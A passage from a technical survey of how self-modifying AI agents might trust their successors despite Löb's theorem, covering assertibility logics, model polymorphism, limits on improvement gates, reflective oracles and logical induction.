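A player could also use quining to recognise its own source code and double whenever Quirrell shows it an exact copy. This gives an endless line of identical successors with no improvement. Replying to Fallenstein's post, Wei Dai extended the idea to successors that are more powerful than the parent:

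```
def AI_Q(n, p):
    if the first f(n) theorems of PA(n) include
       "p never self-destructs, and whenever p doubles
        on a program q, AI_Q(m, q) doubles for some m":
        double
    else:
        take the winnings
```

Here f grows extremely fast. AI_Q at level 3 should double on AI_Q at level 4, or at a vastly higher level, because it can easily prove that its successor doubles only on programs that some version of AI_Q doubles on. The successor is itself such a version. The parent only has to compare what two programs do. It never has to infer that what the successor proves is true, which is the step that Löb's theorem blocks. An outsider who believes that the PA(n) prove only truths can see that the player is safe, because every program in the series accepts only programs that some version of AI_Q would accept, and none of those self-destructs.

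Fallenstein thought it rather limiting to demand that a better agent never do anything that some version of oneself wouldn't. But the rule might still allow a series of real improvements if higher levels of the program came progressively closer to an ideal maximiser.

Yudkowsky at first suspected that such solutions work only when the parent already knows exactly what its successor will do, which would break the Vingean principle. Another commenter responded with a harder version of the game, in which each new program arrives encrypted and both the decryption calculation and the time limit get longer every round. The first program then can't compute what most of its successors will do. The commenter's own quining solution still works if a decryption step is added, and the commenter thought Dai's would too.

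Yudkowsky's more lasting objection was that the rule treats "replace myself with this program" differently from "do this in the world". Suppose an agent uses ordinary actions to build a copy of itself out of transistors. The rule for self-replacement doesn't cover the copy, so the agent would trust a computation inside its own hardware but not the same computation outside it. Yudkowsky's requirement that an agent judge both kinds of action by their predicted consequences became known as the *naturalistic principle*. Fallenstein's solution to the game also treated replacement as a special move but, to Yudkowsky's surprise, parametric polymorphism could be carried over to agents that make no such distinction.

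Dai also suggested that updateless decision theory already contains a quining solution. An agent that chooses a policy evaluates each policy assuming that all its copies follow that policy. It doesn't have to prove separately that a copy it sends into the world will behave well, because the logical counterfactual already includes the copy's behaviour. This connects the problem of reasoning about the agent's own choice with that of reasoning about successors, but only for successors that run the same computation. Yudkowsky counted the proposal among those that violate the Vingean principle, since the agent works out its successor's responses in advance.

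### Acting on a warrant instead of a proof

One could instead keep the theory unchanged and relax the rule for acting. An agent that may take an action after proving A could also be allowed to take it after proving that A is provable. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* notes that this would help an agent whose assistant reports having found a proof of A. It would also help an agent that can quickly show that a proof of A exists when the proof itself would be astronomically long.

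But the simple fix has gaps. An agent might prove "A, or A is provable" without being able to establish either half, although the action would be justified in both cases. Or it might prove that, for each number n, it can prove A(n), without being able to prove that A(n) holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could always make that last step. Weaver shows that no consistent theory containing PA can. Let A(g) be the claim that g does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in the theory. The theory can show that every such claim is provable:

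- If g doesn't code such a proof, a mechanical check establishes this.
- If g does code one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g).

If the theory could then prove that no g codes a proof of 0 = 1, it would prove its own consistency.

Weaver's solution is a new predicate for *assertibility*, written here as W(A) to keep it apart from provability. It means that there is a perfect rational justification for asserting A. The main rules are:

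- A → W(A), which Weaver calls *capture*.
- W(A → B) → (W(A) → W(B)).
- If W(A(n)) holds for every n, then so does W(for every n, A(n)).

The theory does not include the reverse of capture, W(A) → A, which would guarantee that every justification is sound, including any that relied on the rule itself. Weaver also adds an axiom stating that all the main axioms are assertible. It can then be shown within the theory, line by line, that the last line of any proof is assertible, so the theory proves that all its theorems are assertible.

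Under the changed approval rule, W(A) permits any action that A permits. An agent that learns that A is provable infers W(A) and acts. It never infers A, so Löb's theorem does not apply. The rule also fills gaps in what the agent can infer. From "A, or A is provable", it infers W(A) in both cases. If it knows that A(n) is provable for each n, it infers W(A(n)) for each n, and then W of the claim that A(n) holds for all n.

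A sentence L that denies its own assertibility shows what this approach gives up. Assuming L gives ¬W(L) directly and W(L) by capture, which is a contradiction, so the theory proves ¬L. This is harmless by itself, but if the theory also had W(L) → L, it could infer ¬W(L), which is L, and would be inconsistent. Classical logic also causes a problem, because the law of excluded middle gives either W(L) or ¬W(L), and both lead to W(0 = 1), the statement that 0 = 1 is assertible. Weaver therefore uses intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, for statements about assertibility.

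Weaver proves that, with these restrictions and true arithmetic axioms, the theory never proves a false sentence of arithmetic or W of such a sentence. Consistent axioms are not enough, because if they include the false axiom "PA is inconsistent", the theory proves W(0 = 1), and the agent would act on it.

Weaver also covers delegation by counting nested W's, with Wᵏ(G) standing for the goal G with k W's in front. The parent has a constant κ₁ and the successor a constant κ₂, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. Each agent takes an action only after proving that the action leads to Wᵏ(G), where k is the agent's own constant.

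1. The parent knows that the successor will take some action, and will have proved "if I do this, then W^κ₂(G)".
2. Every theorem is assertible, so W(if the successor does this, then W^κ₂(G)).
3. The successor does take the action, so by capture W(the successor does this).
4. Together these give W(W^κ₂(G)), which is W^κ₁(G), the condition for the parent to act.

An endless line of successors needs κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, κ₃ = κ₄ + 1, and so on. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all these equations, because κ₁ would have to be larger than every number. But any finite set of the equations is consistent, so the whole set is too. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. He calls the solution nonstandard, as he does the two constructions in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, and thinks a nonstandard solution is probably unavoidable unless someone changes the problem. The parent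 also gets a warrant for a warrant for a warrant, κ₁ layers deep, rather than a proof that the goal will be achieved.

### Proofs read in a smaller universe

In a 2012 post, Fallenstein mentions that a proof in set theory can be read at several levels, much like a proof about κ. Suppose three collections of sets, each contained in the next, all satisfy the standard axioms. A proof about "models of the axioms" is then valid in the middle collection, where it applies to the smallest, and in the largest, where it applies to both of the others.

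Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar built on this idea in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL, or higher-order logic, is the logic of several widely used proof-checking programs. Fallenstein and Kumar implemented the rule "if φ is provable, then φ" in one of these, HOL4, by assuming a large cardinal, a set so big that its existence doesn't follow from the usual axioms. They used this set to construct a model of HOL inside HOL. Everything HOL proves is true in the model, and their software shows that φ means the same inside the model as outside, so if φ is provable, it is true.

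The reasoner can take the step that Löb's theorem forbids because it assumes one more level of sets than the proofs it trusts do. For a series of self-replacing systems, Fallenstein and Kumar assume an infinite hierarchy of levels and don't specify which one the proofs use. They call this *model polymorphism*. The drawback is that the agent must accept a strong assumption about infinite sets without proof, even if its goal only concerns an ordinary object such as a vault door.

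Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, asked outside experts to review this paper and others from MIRI. In its published comments on the reviews, MIRI quotes a reviewer's observation that the paper implements the reflection principle but has no case study using it. This is an important gap in a method for verifying systems that replace themselves, because the implementation shows that a computer can check the reasoning but not how hard it would be to verify an actual successor.

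### Why these agents settle for good enough

The agents in these constructions accept any action that they can prove achieves a fixed goal G, or is safe, even if another action would be better. This makes it much easier for a parent to approve a successor. The parent only has to get from "the successor has proved that this action achieves G" to something close to "this action achieves G", and it can ignore the actions that the successor passes over.

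A maximiser can't use this construction, because it has to show that handing over is at least as good as every alternative. That requires upper limits on the value of the alternatives, and the successor's proofs supply only a lower limit on the value of the chosen action. One alternative is to wait and perhaps approve a better successor later. The value of waiting depends on what the parent's own future proofs are worth, so the comparison raises the same question of self-trust that the construction was meant to settle. The agent may also never take the alternative actions, so proofs about them may be spurious.

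The small losses along the way also matter more. Going from κ to κ − 1 is harmless if the agent only has to pass a test, but if it compares two options closely, the loss could make keeping the old code look slightly better than handing over to an equally good successor.

Even a pass mark leaves some choices undetermined. The agents in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft may do anything that achieves the goal or counts as doing nothing. A commenter pointed out that shutting oneself down counts as doing nothing, so the rule doesn't settle whether such an agent should do it. Yudkowsky replied that allowing an agent to shut down is a separate issue from an agent shutting down because it distrusts its own later reasoning. He wrote that parametric polymorphism removes distrust of successors, but that work on self-trust was still going on. Research on tiling for expected-utility maximisers has to deal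 directly with how an agent compares such options.

### Logics of knowledge without introspection

Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, looks for logics in which Löb's theorem can't be derived at all. The paper concerns the logics that philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use to describe what agents know and believe. Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ". The most common logic of knowledge, S5, has these axioms, among others:

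- Truth: Kφ → φ.
- Negative introspection: if the agent doesn't know φ, it knows that it doesn't.

The axioms of S5 together imply positive introspection, Kφ → KKφ, so an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. Positive introspection has the same form as the third derivability condition, D3, and the basic rules of S5 correspond to D1 and D2. If the agent can also form sentences about its own knowledge, Löb's theorem holds for K. Since Kφ → φ is an axiom, the agent then knows every sentence, including false ones. The standard logic of belief fails similarly, because it combines positive introspection with the axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction.

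Ahrenbach drops the introspection axioms for both knowledge and belief. The logic keeps the principles that knowledge is true, that knowledge implies belief, and that beliefs are consistent. It adds the condition that the agent believes φ only if it does not also believe that it doesn't know φ. A stronger condition, that the agent believes all its beliefs to be knowledge, would bring back positive introspection for belief.

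Such an agent can no longer go from knowing φ to knowing that it knows φ. It can still say that, for all it knows, it does know φ. As Ahrenbach acknowledges, this weaker principle already follows from the truth axiom. If the agent knew that it didn't know φ, then it wouldn't know φ.

Ahrenbach's logics avoid Löb's theorem but not an argument due to Richard Montague, which uses the sentence D, "The agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent does not know D. This is what D states, so the logic has proved D. The logic also has a rule that agents know all theorems, so the agent knows D, which is a contradiction. The contradiction follows from the truth axiom and this rule, both of which Ahrenbach keeps, without any use of introspection. The logics could avoid it by excluding sentences like D, but Ahrenbach criticises the standard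 logics for needing this kind of exclusion.

The approach also offers little to an agent that searches for proofs. A designer can leave positive introspection out of a description of knowledge but can't drop D3, because D3 is a fact about provability in PA. Ahrenbach does not propose a rule for approving successors either.

### No procedure certifies every improvement

A different kind of limit applies to parents that don't rely on proofs. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider any automatic gate that decides whether to replace one program with another. The gate may be a test suite, a reward model or a proof checker, as long as it always halts with an answer. They prove that no such gate can be both *sound*, accepting only real improvements, and *complete*, accepting all of them.

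Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and otherwise scores 0. Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that its score is 0. By Kleene's recursion theorem there is a program q that has access to its own text and does this:

```
def q(x):
    if V(p, source_of_q) == "accept":
        return 0
    else:
        return 1
```

If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is not sound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete. This is the contrary program again, with the gate in place of the predictor. The same proof works for any score that depends only on what a program computes and is higher for some programs than for others.

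Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, which says that no algorithm can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. But they also show that an easier task is impossible. Suppose a searcher receives the code of a program that generates proposals, and only has to return one improvement on p if there is any. Someone can write a generator whose first proposal outputs 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and whose other proposals are all copies of p. The searcher then either picks a worthless proposal or misses the only improvement on the list.

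Randomness doesn't help either. If a gate tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time, another program can try every possible series of tosses and take the majority answer, which is always correct. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an opponent to construct q, but q still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a computable procedure.

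The Löbian obstacle is a different limit. It affects a parent that wants to approve one particular successor, which may be an honest copy of itself, because a consistent theory can't prove its own soundness. A different theory can remove the obstacle, as the chain of PA(n) shows for a limited number of generations. The result of Moser and colleagues is about a single gate that must judge every possible pair of programs correctly, and it holds whatever theory the gate uses. It doesn't prevent a gate from approving any particular good successor. A way around the Löbian obstacle wouldn't provide a complete gate, because a parent could fully trust its successor's proofs and still miss improvements that nobody can prove.

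### Modifications that carry their own proof

A gate can easily be sound by rejecting every modification, or complete by accepting every one. Moser and colleagues suggest *proof-carrying updates* as a more useful way to keep soundness. Each proposed modification comes with a proof that it is an improvement, and the gate accepts the modification only if a fixed, sound proof system confirms the proof. The gate doesn't have to find the proof, and checking a finite proof always finishes. They regard Schmidhuber's Gödel machine as the best-known design of this kind.

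Such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. If a program q outputs 1, replacing p with q is an improvement exactly when p never outputs 1 on input 0, which may be because p runs forever. If a program could list all improvements, one could determine whether a given p outputs 1 on input 0 by running p while watching the list for its replacement by q. That would solve the halting problem, so no program can list all improvements. But a program can list everything the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs, so the gate can't accept every improvement. It can't miss only finitely many either, because adding those to the program's list would make the list complete.

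Calling the proof system "sound" assumes that it proves only truths. The designers believe this, but the system can't prove it about itself. That does no harm as long as modifications leave the checker alone. But to justify installing a new checker that uses the same theory, a proof would have to show that whatever the new checker accepts is a real improvement, which is the Löbian obstacle again. Proof-carrying updates therefore suit a system with a protected checker, but they don't by themselves let an agent approve a successor that makes its own judgements.

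### Tests with a time limit

A gate can be both sound and complete if it counts only the results that each program produces within a fixed number of steps, T, as Moser and colleagues do. If the number of proposals is also finite, the gate can run them all. The contrary program no longer works, because it would have to run the gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use a similar limit in a program that examines itself. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program that simulates its own source code for a limited time, scores the result and outputs a modified version. This is an ordinary application of the theorem, although they describe the limit inconsistently, as "at least" T steps in one place and no more than T in another. They conjecture that only systems with this kind of introspection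 can keep improving without human help. They also write that Löb's theorem makes fully formalised self-proof impossible, which is too strong, because the theorem rules out only a general proof of soundness.

Their construction is still a clear example of an agent that models its own computation but has no grounds for trusting its successors. The simulation covers only the program's first T steps, so a modified version that scores well in those steps may do anything afterwards.

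Moser and colleagues show how much can go wrong beyond the limit, even without self-reference or an opponent. Suppose the original program solves all ten tasks correctly but too slowly to count. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly but stop solving another altogether. The measured score rises each time, so the gate accepts every update. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, but nobody knows how fast such losses could build up if the source of the updates adapted to the schedule of these tests.

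## Predicting oneself with the help of an oracle

A predictor that must give a contrary program one definite answer will always be wrong, because the program reads the answer and does the opposite. The contradiction disappears if the predictor may answer at random or with a small margin of error. From 2013 on, several researchers used this to describe agents whose model of the world includes themselves. Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators*, a research project description, that work on successors had begun in formal logic because logic had well-developed tools for self-reference, which probability theory lacked.

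### A probability assignment that describes itself

By Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936, a consistent language rich enough for arithmetic can't contain a predicate for its own truth. If it did, one could use the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence amounting to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly if it weren't. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two common responses. One is to discuss truth only in a second, richer language. The other is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, but then the language can't express which sentences those are, and there may be any number of them.

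The draft itself, by Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, replaces truth with probability. Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language, including sentences about P. P should be *coherent*, meaning that it obeys the usual laws: logical truths have probability 1, and P(A) is always the sum of P(A and B) and P(A and not B). It should also satisfy a *reflection principle*. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

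**If a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.**

If P gives rain a probability of 0.7, then P is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. But P doesn't have to be certain that it is exactly 0.7.

This small allowance is enough to deal with a sentence G that states "P(G) < 1/2":

- If P(G) were below 1/2, P would be certain of this. But this is what G states, so P(G) would be 1.
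- If P(G) were above 1/2, P would be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- Therefore P(G) = 1/2. P is certain that P(G) is as close to 1/2 as anyone cares to specify, but gives only even odds that it is below 1/2.

A graph of the value that the principle requires P(G) to have, plotted against its actual value, shows why a consistent value exists. The required value is 1 when the actual value is below 1/2 and 0 when it is above. At exactly 1/2, the principle allows any value from 0 to 1, so a vertical line joins the two flat parts. The joined graph must cross the diagonal, where the required and actual values are equal, and it does so at 1/2. If P had to be exactly right about its own values, then at 1/2 it would assign probability 1 to the statement that P(G) is not below 1/2. The required value there would be 0, and the graph would jump over the diagonal.

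Kakutani's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to all sentences at once. Each coherent assignment is a point in a space with one dimension per sentence. Each point P has a corresponding set, which contains the coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every true statement of the form a < P(φ) < b. This set always has a member, because we can interpret the sentences as being about that particular P and give each one 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Averaging two members gives another member. The strict inequalities rule out jumps, because if P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the same holds for every assignment close enough to P. Under these conditions, the theorem guarantees that some P belongs to its own set, so it describes itself correctly. The proof doesn't show how to compute this P.

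A P that describes itself this way gives probability 1/2 to the claim that P(G) is below 1/2, yet it is certain that the gap is less than 1/10, less than 1/100, and so on. No ordinary positive number is smaller than all of these, so wherever the claim holds, the gap must be infinitely small. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent P that satisfies the principle gives probability 1 to *non-standard models*, structures that obey the axioms of arithmetic but contain extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary whole number.

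A result closer to the problem of successors comes from *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*. A coherent P that satisfies the principle must give probability zero to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle. This resembles Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that used P to judge a successor with the same P would therefore be certain that the successor's probabilities were incoherent or violated that version of the principle.

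### An oracle that may answer at random

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) applies the same idea to programs. An agent can't always predict another by running it, because the other may be running the agent. A halting oracle doesn't solve this, since it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that call a halting oracle.

A *reflective oracle*, written O, answers questions about programs that may toss coins and may call O themselves. Each query names a program M, which always halts and returns 0 or 1, and a threshold p:

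- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer either way, and it may choose at random with any probability.

A contrary program can put its question to O:

```
def M():
    return 1 - O(M, 1/2)
```

Let x be the probability that O answers 1, so that M returns 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were above 1/2, O would always answer 1 and M would never return 1. If it were below 1/2, O would always answer 0 and M would always return 1. Both cases are contradictory, so x must be 1/2. M still returns the opposite of every answer it gets, but no answer is wrong, because O may answer either way when the probability equals the threshold. If M's threshold were 0.3, O would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7, so that M returned 1 with probability 0.3.

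This makes the oracle only slightly less informative. For the program above, it always answers 1 at a threshold of 0.499 and always answers 0 at 0.501. A program can therefore use O to find any such probability to within any positive error, but it can't rely on O to determine whether the probability is exactly 1/2.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that reflective oracles exist, again with a version of Kakutani's theorem. They also extend the definition to programs that may run forever. O must then answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if M returns 0 with probability greater than 1 − p. Otherwise, O may answer either way.

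### Matching pennies between two agents

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, needs only one call to the oracle to choose between them. Suppose that its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let W(a) be the world program with the agent's output replaced by *a*. Now take a program E that returns 1 with probability

(expected utility of W(1) − expected utility of W(0) + 1) / 2.

E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent returns the oracle's answer, O(E, 1/2). For example, if action 0 is worth 1 and action 1 is worth 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the better action. W may contain other agents of the same design whose code refers back to this agent, which Kleene's recursion theorem allows. Each agent makes one oracle call and stops, so none of them enters an infinite regress.

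In matching pennies, two players each choose heads (1) or tails (0). The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The first player chooses heads with probability p, and the second with probability q.

For the first player, heads is worth q and tails is worth 1 − q. The formula gives (q − (1 − q) + 1)/2 = q, so this player in effect asks the oracle whether q is above 1/2. For the second player, heads is worth 1 − p and tails is worth p, so the formula gives 1 − p, and this player asks whether 1 − p is above 1/2. The oracle's answers have to fit together:

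1. Suppose q is above 1/2. Then the oracle always tells the first player to choose heads, so p = 1. Now 1 − p is 0, so it always tells the second player to choose tails, and q = 0, which is a contradiction.
2. Suppose q is below 1/2. Then p = 0, so 1 − p is 1 and q = 1, which is another contradiction.
3. So q = 1/2. If 1 − p were above or below 1/2, q would be 1 or 0, so p = 1/2 as well.

Both queries are exactly at the threshold, and the oracle has to answer each with a fair coin. The coin is fair only because the stakes are symmetrical. Let q be the probability that the second player chooses heads. If the first player valued a match on tails at 1/2 instead of 1, heads would be worth q to the first player and tails (1 − q)/2. These are equal at q = 1/3, so the oracle's answers would lead the second player to choose heads a third of the time, while the first player would still choose heads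 half the time.

These strategies form a *Nash equilibrium*, the standard solution in game theory, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this design play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries as a reflective oracle must. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the agents play it. In classical game theory, the players are specified separately from the rest of the world and can randomise, whereas here they are part of a world program and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers. The outcome resembles Joyce's treatment of Death in Damascus, in which the agent's expectation about its own act settles at the point where both cities look equally good.

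The oracle makes predictions but doesn't supply counterfactuals, so somebody has to give the agent the function W, which describes what would happen if its output were different. Fallenstein and colleagues use the causal version, in which only the agent's own output changes, so two identical agents of this kind defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

A game can also have several equilibria. If two players each win a dollar for choosing the same action, they can both choose 0, both choose 1, or both toss a coin. The oracle determines which of these happens, and the players coordinate because they share it. If one player's oracle favoured 0 and the other's favoured 1, they would always choose different actions while each confidently expected a match.

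### Learning about a world that contains other learners

The agents in matching pennies know the program they are part of, but a real agent has to learn about its world and the other agents in it. A Bayesian agent does this by giving each hypothesis in a set a prior probability and updating on what it observes. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players who do this in a repeated game, and always choose the best response to their beliefs, end up close to a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires a *grain of truth*, meaning that each player's prior gives positive probability to what the others will actually do.

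This condition is hard to meet, as Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Suppose the first player considers a set of policies the second might follow. The second player's best response may not be in the set. If the first player adds it, the first player's own best response changes, perhaps to something the second player hasn't considered. If the second player then adds that policy, the second player's best response changes again, and so on.

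Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power, has the same problem. It considers every environment that a program can generate, even a program that may stop producing output, and gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. No program of this kind can compute AIXI itself, so its hypotheses don't include a world containing a second AIXI.

Reflective oracles provide a set of hypotheses large enough to contain the agents who use it. If the hypotheses are programs that may call the oracle, an agent that calls it to find its best response is also such a program, so other agents can include that agent among their hypotheses. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of policies that meets Kalai and Lehrer's requirements. In its example, a player of rock, paper, scissors has noticed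 that the opponent usually chooses rock. A Bayesian player may well respond with paper, although the equilibrium strategy in classical game theory is to choose at random. But if the grain of truth condition holds, the players' strategies eventually approach an equilibrium.

Some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer, although the program may never be able to determine that it has reached it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* takes this as a sign that something like such an oracle is at least distantly plausible in the real world, but finds it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same one. That assumption looks like the more serious difficulty, because the players have no evident way to agree on an oracle before they interact.

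### Agents that predict their own actions

In most of this work, the agent has hypotheses about its environment and chooses its own policy separately. Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, instead use hypotheses about whole *universes*. A universe gives probabilities for everything in the agent's history, which alternates between its actions and what it perceives. The agent averages its universes, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, and the resulting mixture has two parts:

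- The *self-model* gives the probability of each possible next action, given the history so far.
- The *environment model* gives the probability of what the agent will perceive next, given the history and the action.

The agent updates its beliefs about universes after its own actions as well as its perceptions, so it can learn something about the rest of the world by acting. Meulemans and colleagues call this self-prediction, meaning that the agent has probabilities for its own outputs, not just a description of its own code.

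The simplest version of the agent plans one step ahead. It evaluates each possible next action by assuming that it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. Because the agent has chosen the action that looked best at each past step, the self-model learns to predict that it will keep doing so. Another version plans its whole future without using the self-model, but the self-model still learns to predict what the agent does.

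If the prior gives a grain of truth to the actual universe, including the agent itself, a theorem guarantees that the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities. These include predictions of its own actions and of other learning agents' behaviour, and the world can change over time. To show that a prior can meet this condition, Meulemans and colleagues need a predictor that can consider worlds containing agents that use that same predictor. An ordinary universal predictor is not enough. They cite work by Wyeth and Hutter in which an agent plans with an ordinary universal predictor and the agent's own behaviour falls outside the predictor's hypotheses.

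Meulemans and colleagues' solution is the *reflective universal inductor*. Its hypotheses are programs that may use the inductor's own predictions, and like AIXI it gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. The definition is circular, like that of a reflective oracle, because the inductor's predictions depend on what the programs do, which in turn depends on those predictions. They prove that an inductor with the required consistency exists. They present it as an alternative to reflective oracles, which they also extend to agents that are part of their universe. Both constructions give a set of hypotheses that includes all computable universes and meets the grain-of-truth condition.

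### How similar agents come to cooperate

The agents compare actions by conditional probability, as EDT agents do, so they would presumably also pay the predictor who writes about termites. Meulemans and colleagues say they chose this approach because it makes more cooperation possible and suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities. They leave functional decision theory aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

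An agent's action can be evidence about another agent when the two are alike. Meulemans and colleagues measure this for a universe made up of a policy π for the agent and an environment ν:

similarity = log( w(π and ν together) / (w(π) × w(ν)) ),

where w is the agent's prior. Suppose that you are equally likely to be running either of two programs and are certain that the other player is running the same one. Each of the two possible universes has probability 1/2, but if the programs were independent it would have probability 1/4. The ratio is 2, which makes the similarity one bit. If the similarity is zero in every universe, the agent behaves exactly like one that treats itself as separate from the world.

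In their main example, two identical agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each cares only about the current round. They don't know that they are identical. Each starts with a probability α that the other is a copy of itself, and otherwise treats the other's policy as an independent draw from its prior over policies. Let c be the probability that an independently drawn policy cooperates in the first round:

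- If the agent cooperates, the other cooperates with probability α + (1 − α)c, so cooperating is worth 2α + 2(1 − α)c.
- If the agent defects, the other cooperates with probability (1 − α)c, so defecting is worth 1 + 2(1 − α)c.

Cooperating is better when α is above 1/2. If α is lower, both agents defect, but mutual defection is also evidence that the other agent is a copy, because copies always do the same thing and strangers need not. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have defected in every round so far. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the other agent is a copy after these rounds is α / (α + (1 − α)m).

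Suppose, for instance, that α = 0.2 and that m is 0.5 after one round, 0.3 after two and 0.2 after three. The probability that the other agent is a copy rises from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.45 and 0.56. It passes 1/2 only after the third round, so both agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. But if m never falls below 0.3, because the prior gives that much weight to policies that always defect against a defector, the probability never reaches 1/2 and the agents defect forever.

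Meulemans and colleagues argue that Occam's razor favours a large α, because a universe with two copies of an agent has a description about half as long as one with two different agents. But this compares a copy with one particular different agent. A great many different agents are possible, and together they may have as much weight as the copy, so the argument alone doesn't establish that α is large enough.

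They prove in general that such agents, given the grain of truth, converge on what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent chooses the best response to its own beliefs and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs, up to a small error. Both permanent cooperation and permanent defection qualify, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Once the agents always cooperate, neither tests its belief about what would happen if it defected. In the limit, defection has probability zero, and the conditional probability given defection is 0/0 again. Meulemans and colleagues define it by taking a limit in which the agent gives probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, and ε shrinks to zero. For every ε above zero, "if I defect, the other defects" has probability 1, so cooperating remains the best response. But if the agent instead gave ε to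 the case in which it defects and the other cooperates, defection would be the best response, even though mutual cooperation would still have probability 1 in the limit. The agent's prior, or an outside rule about how the players are related, has to determine which limit to use.

An agent can also keep a bad belief about an action it never takes. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian agent convinced that any departure from its current policy would be catastrophic. It never departs, so it never learns otherwise. The belief persists much as a spurious proof does, but because of a lack of evidence rather than the principle of explosion.

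### Why looking ahead is not trust

Demski objects that these constructions avoid the hardest part of reasoning about successors. With a reflective oracle, a computation can look ahead to the output of any other computation, including itself, which Demski calls a sort of prophecy. According to *Seeking Collaborators*, we don't seem to live in a universe where this is feasible. A theorem about agents with this power therefore doesn't show how to meet the Vingean principle's requirement of trusting a successor without predicting it.

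In the example of the vault that opens only for a prime number, a parent with a reflective oracle can ask whether the successor will send 91 with probability greater than 1/2. The successor is deterministic and does not send 91, so the probability is 0 and the oracle always answers no. The parent can then approve the successor without proving that its theory is sound, but only because it has looked up what the successor will do.

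Demski's objection to reflective oracles and Christiano's self-describing probabilities predates the paper by Meulemans and colleagues, but it seems to apply to the reflective universal inductor as well. An agent with the inductor may be unsure which universe it is in, but it can work out what each of its hypotheses implies, including those that contain agents as powerful as itself. Limit-computability doesn't answer the objection, because a parent that has to decide now can't wait for the guesses to stop changing. Demski considers logical inductors a more realistic starting point. They assign probabilities to claims that nobody has yet had time to compute.

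The models still show that an agent's picture of the world can, without contradiction, include the agent itself and accurate probabilities for its own actions. Fallenstein and colleagues suggest using them to separate the effects of limited computing power from those of being part of the world one reasons about. Random play in matching pennies comes from being part of the world, since it remains when the players have an oracle. The need to trust a successor without foreseeing its actions comes from limited computing power, since an oracle removes it.

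## Estimating one's own action under logical uncertainty

A real agent has no oracle, and for most decisions it won't find a proof of what each action leads to, but it can still make estimates. The natural rule is to rate each action *a* by the expected utility of the world given that the agent's own computation returns *a*, written E(U() | A() = a), and to take the action with the highest rating. This is evidential decision theory (EDT) applied to a mathematical fact. To follow the rule, the agent must assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic, including sentences about its own output, before it knows which are true.

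### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, describes a way to compute such probabilities by treating beliefs as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner posts prices and has to buy or sell at them, so a price of $0.50 means a probability of 50%. A slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences as the trading goes on.

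A *trader* is a program that looks at the prices so far and decides what to buy and sell. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, state the *logical induction criterion* roughly as follows:

**A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits from its prices.**

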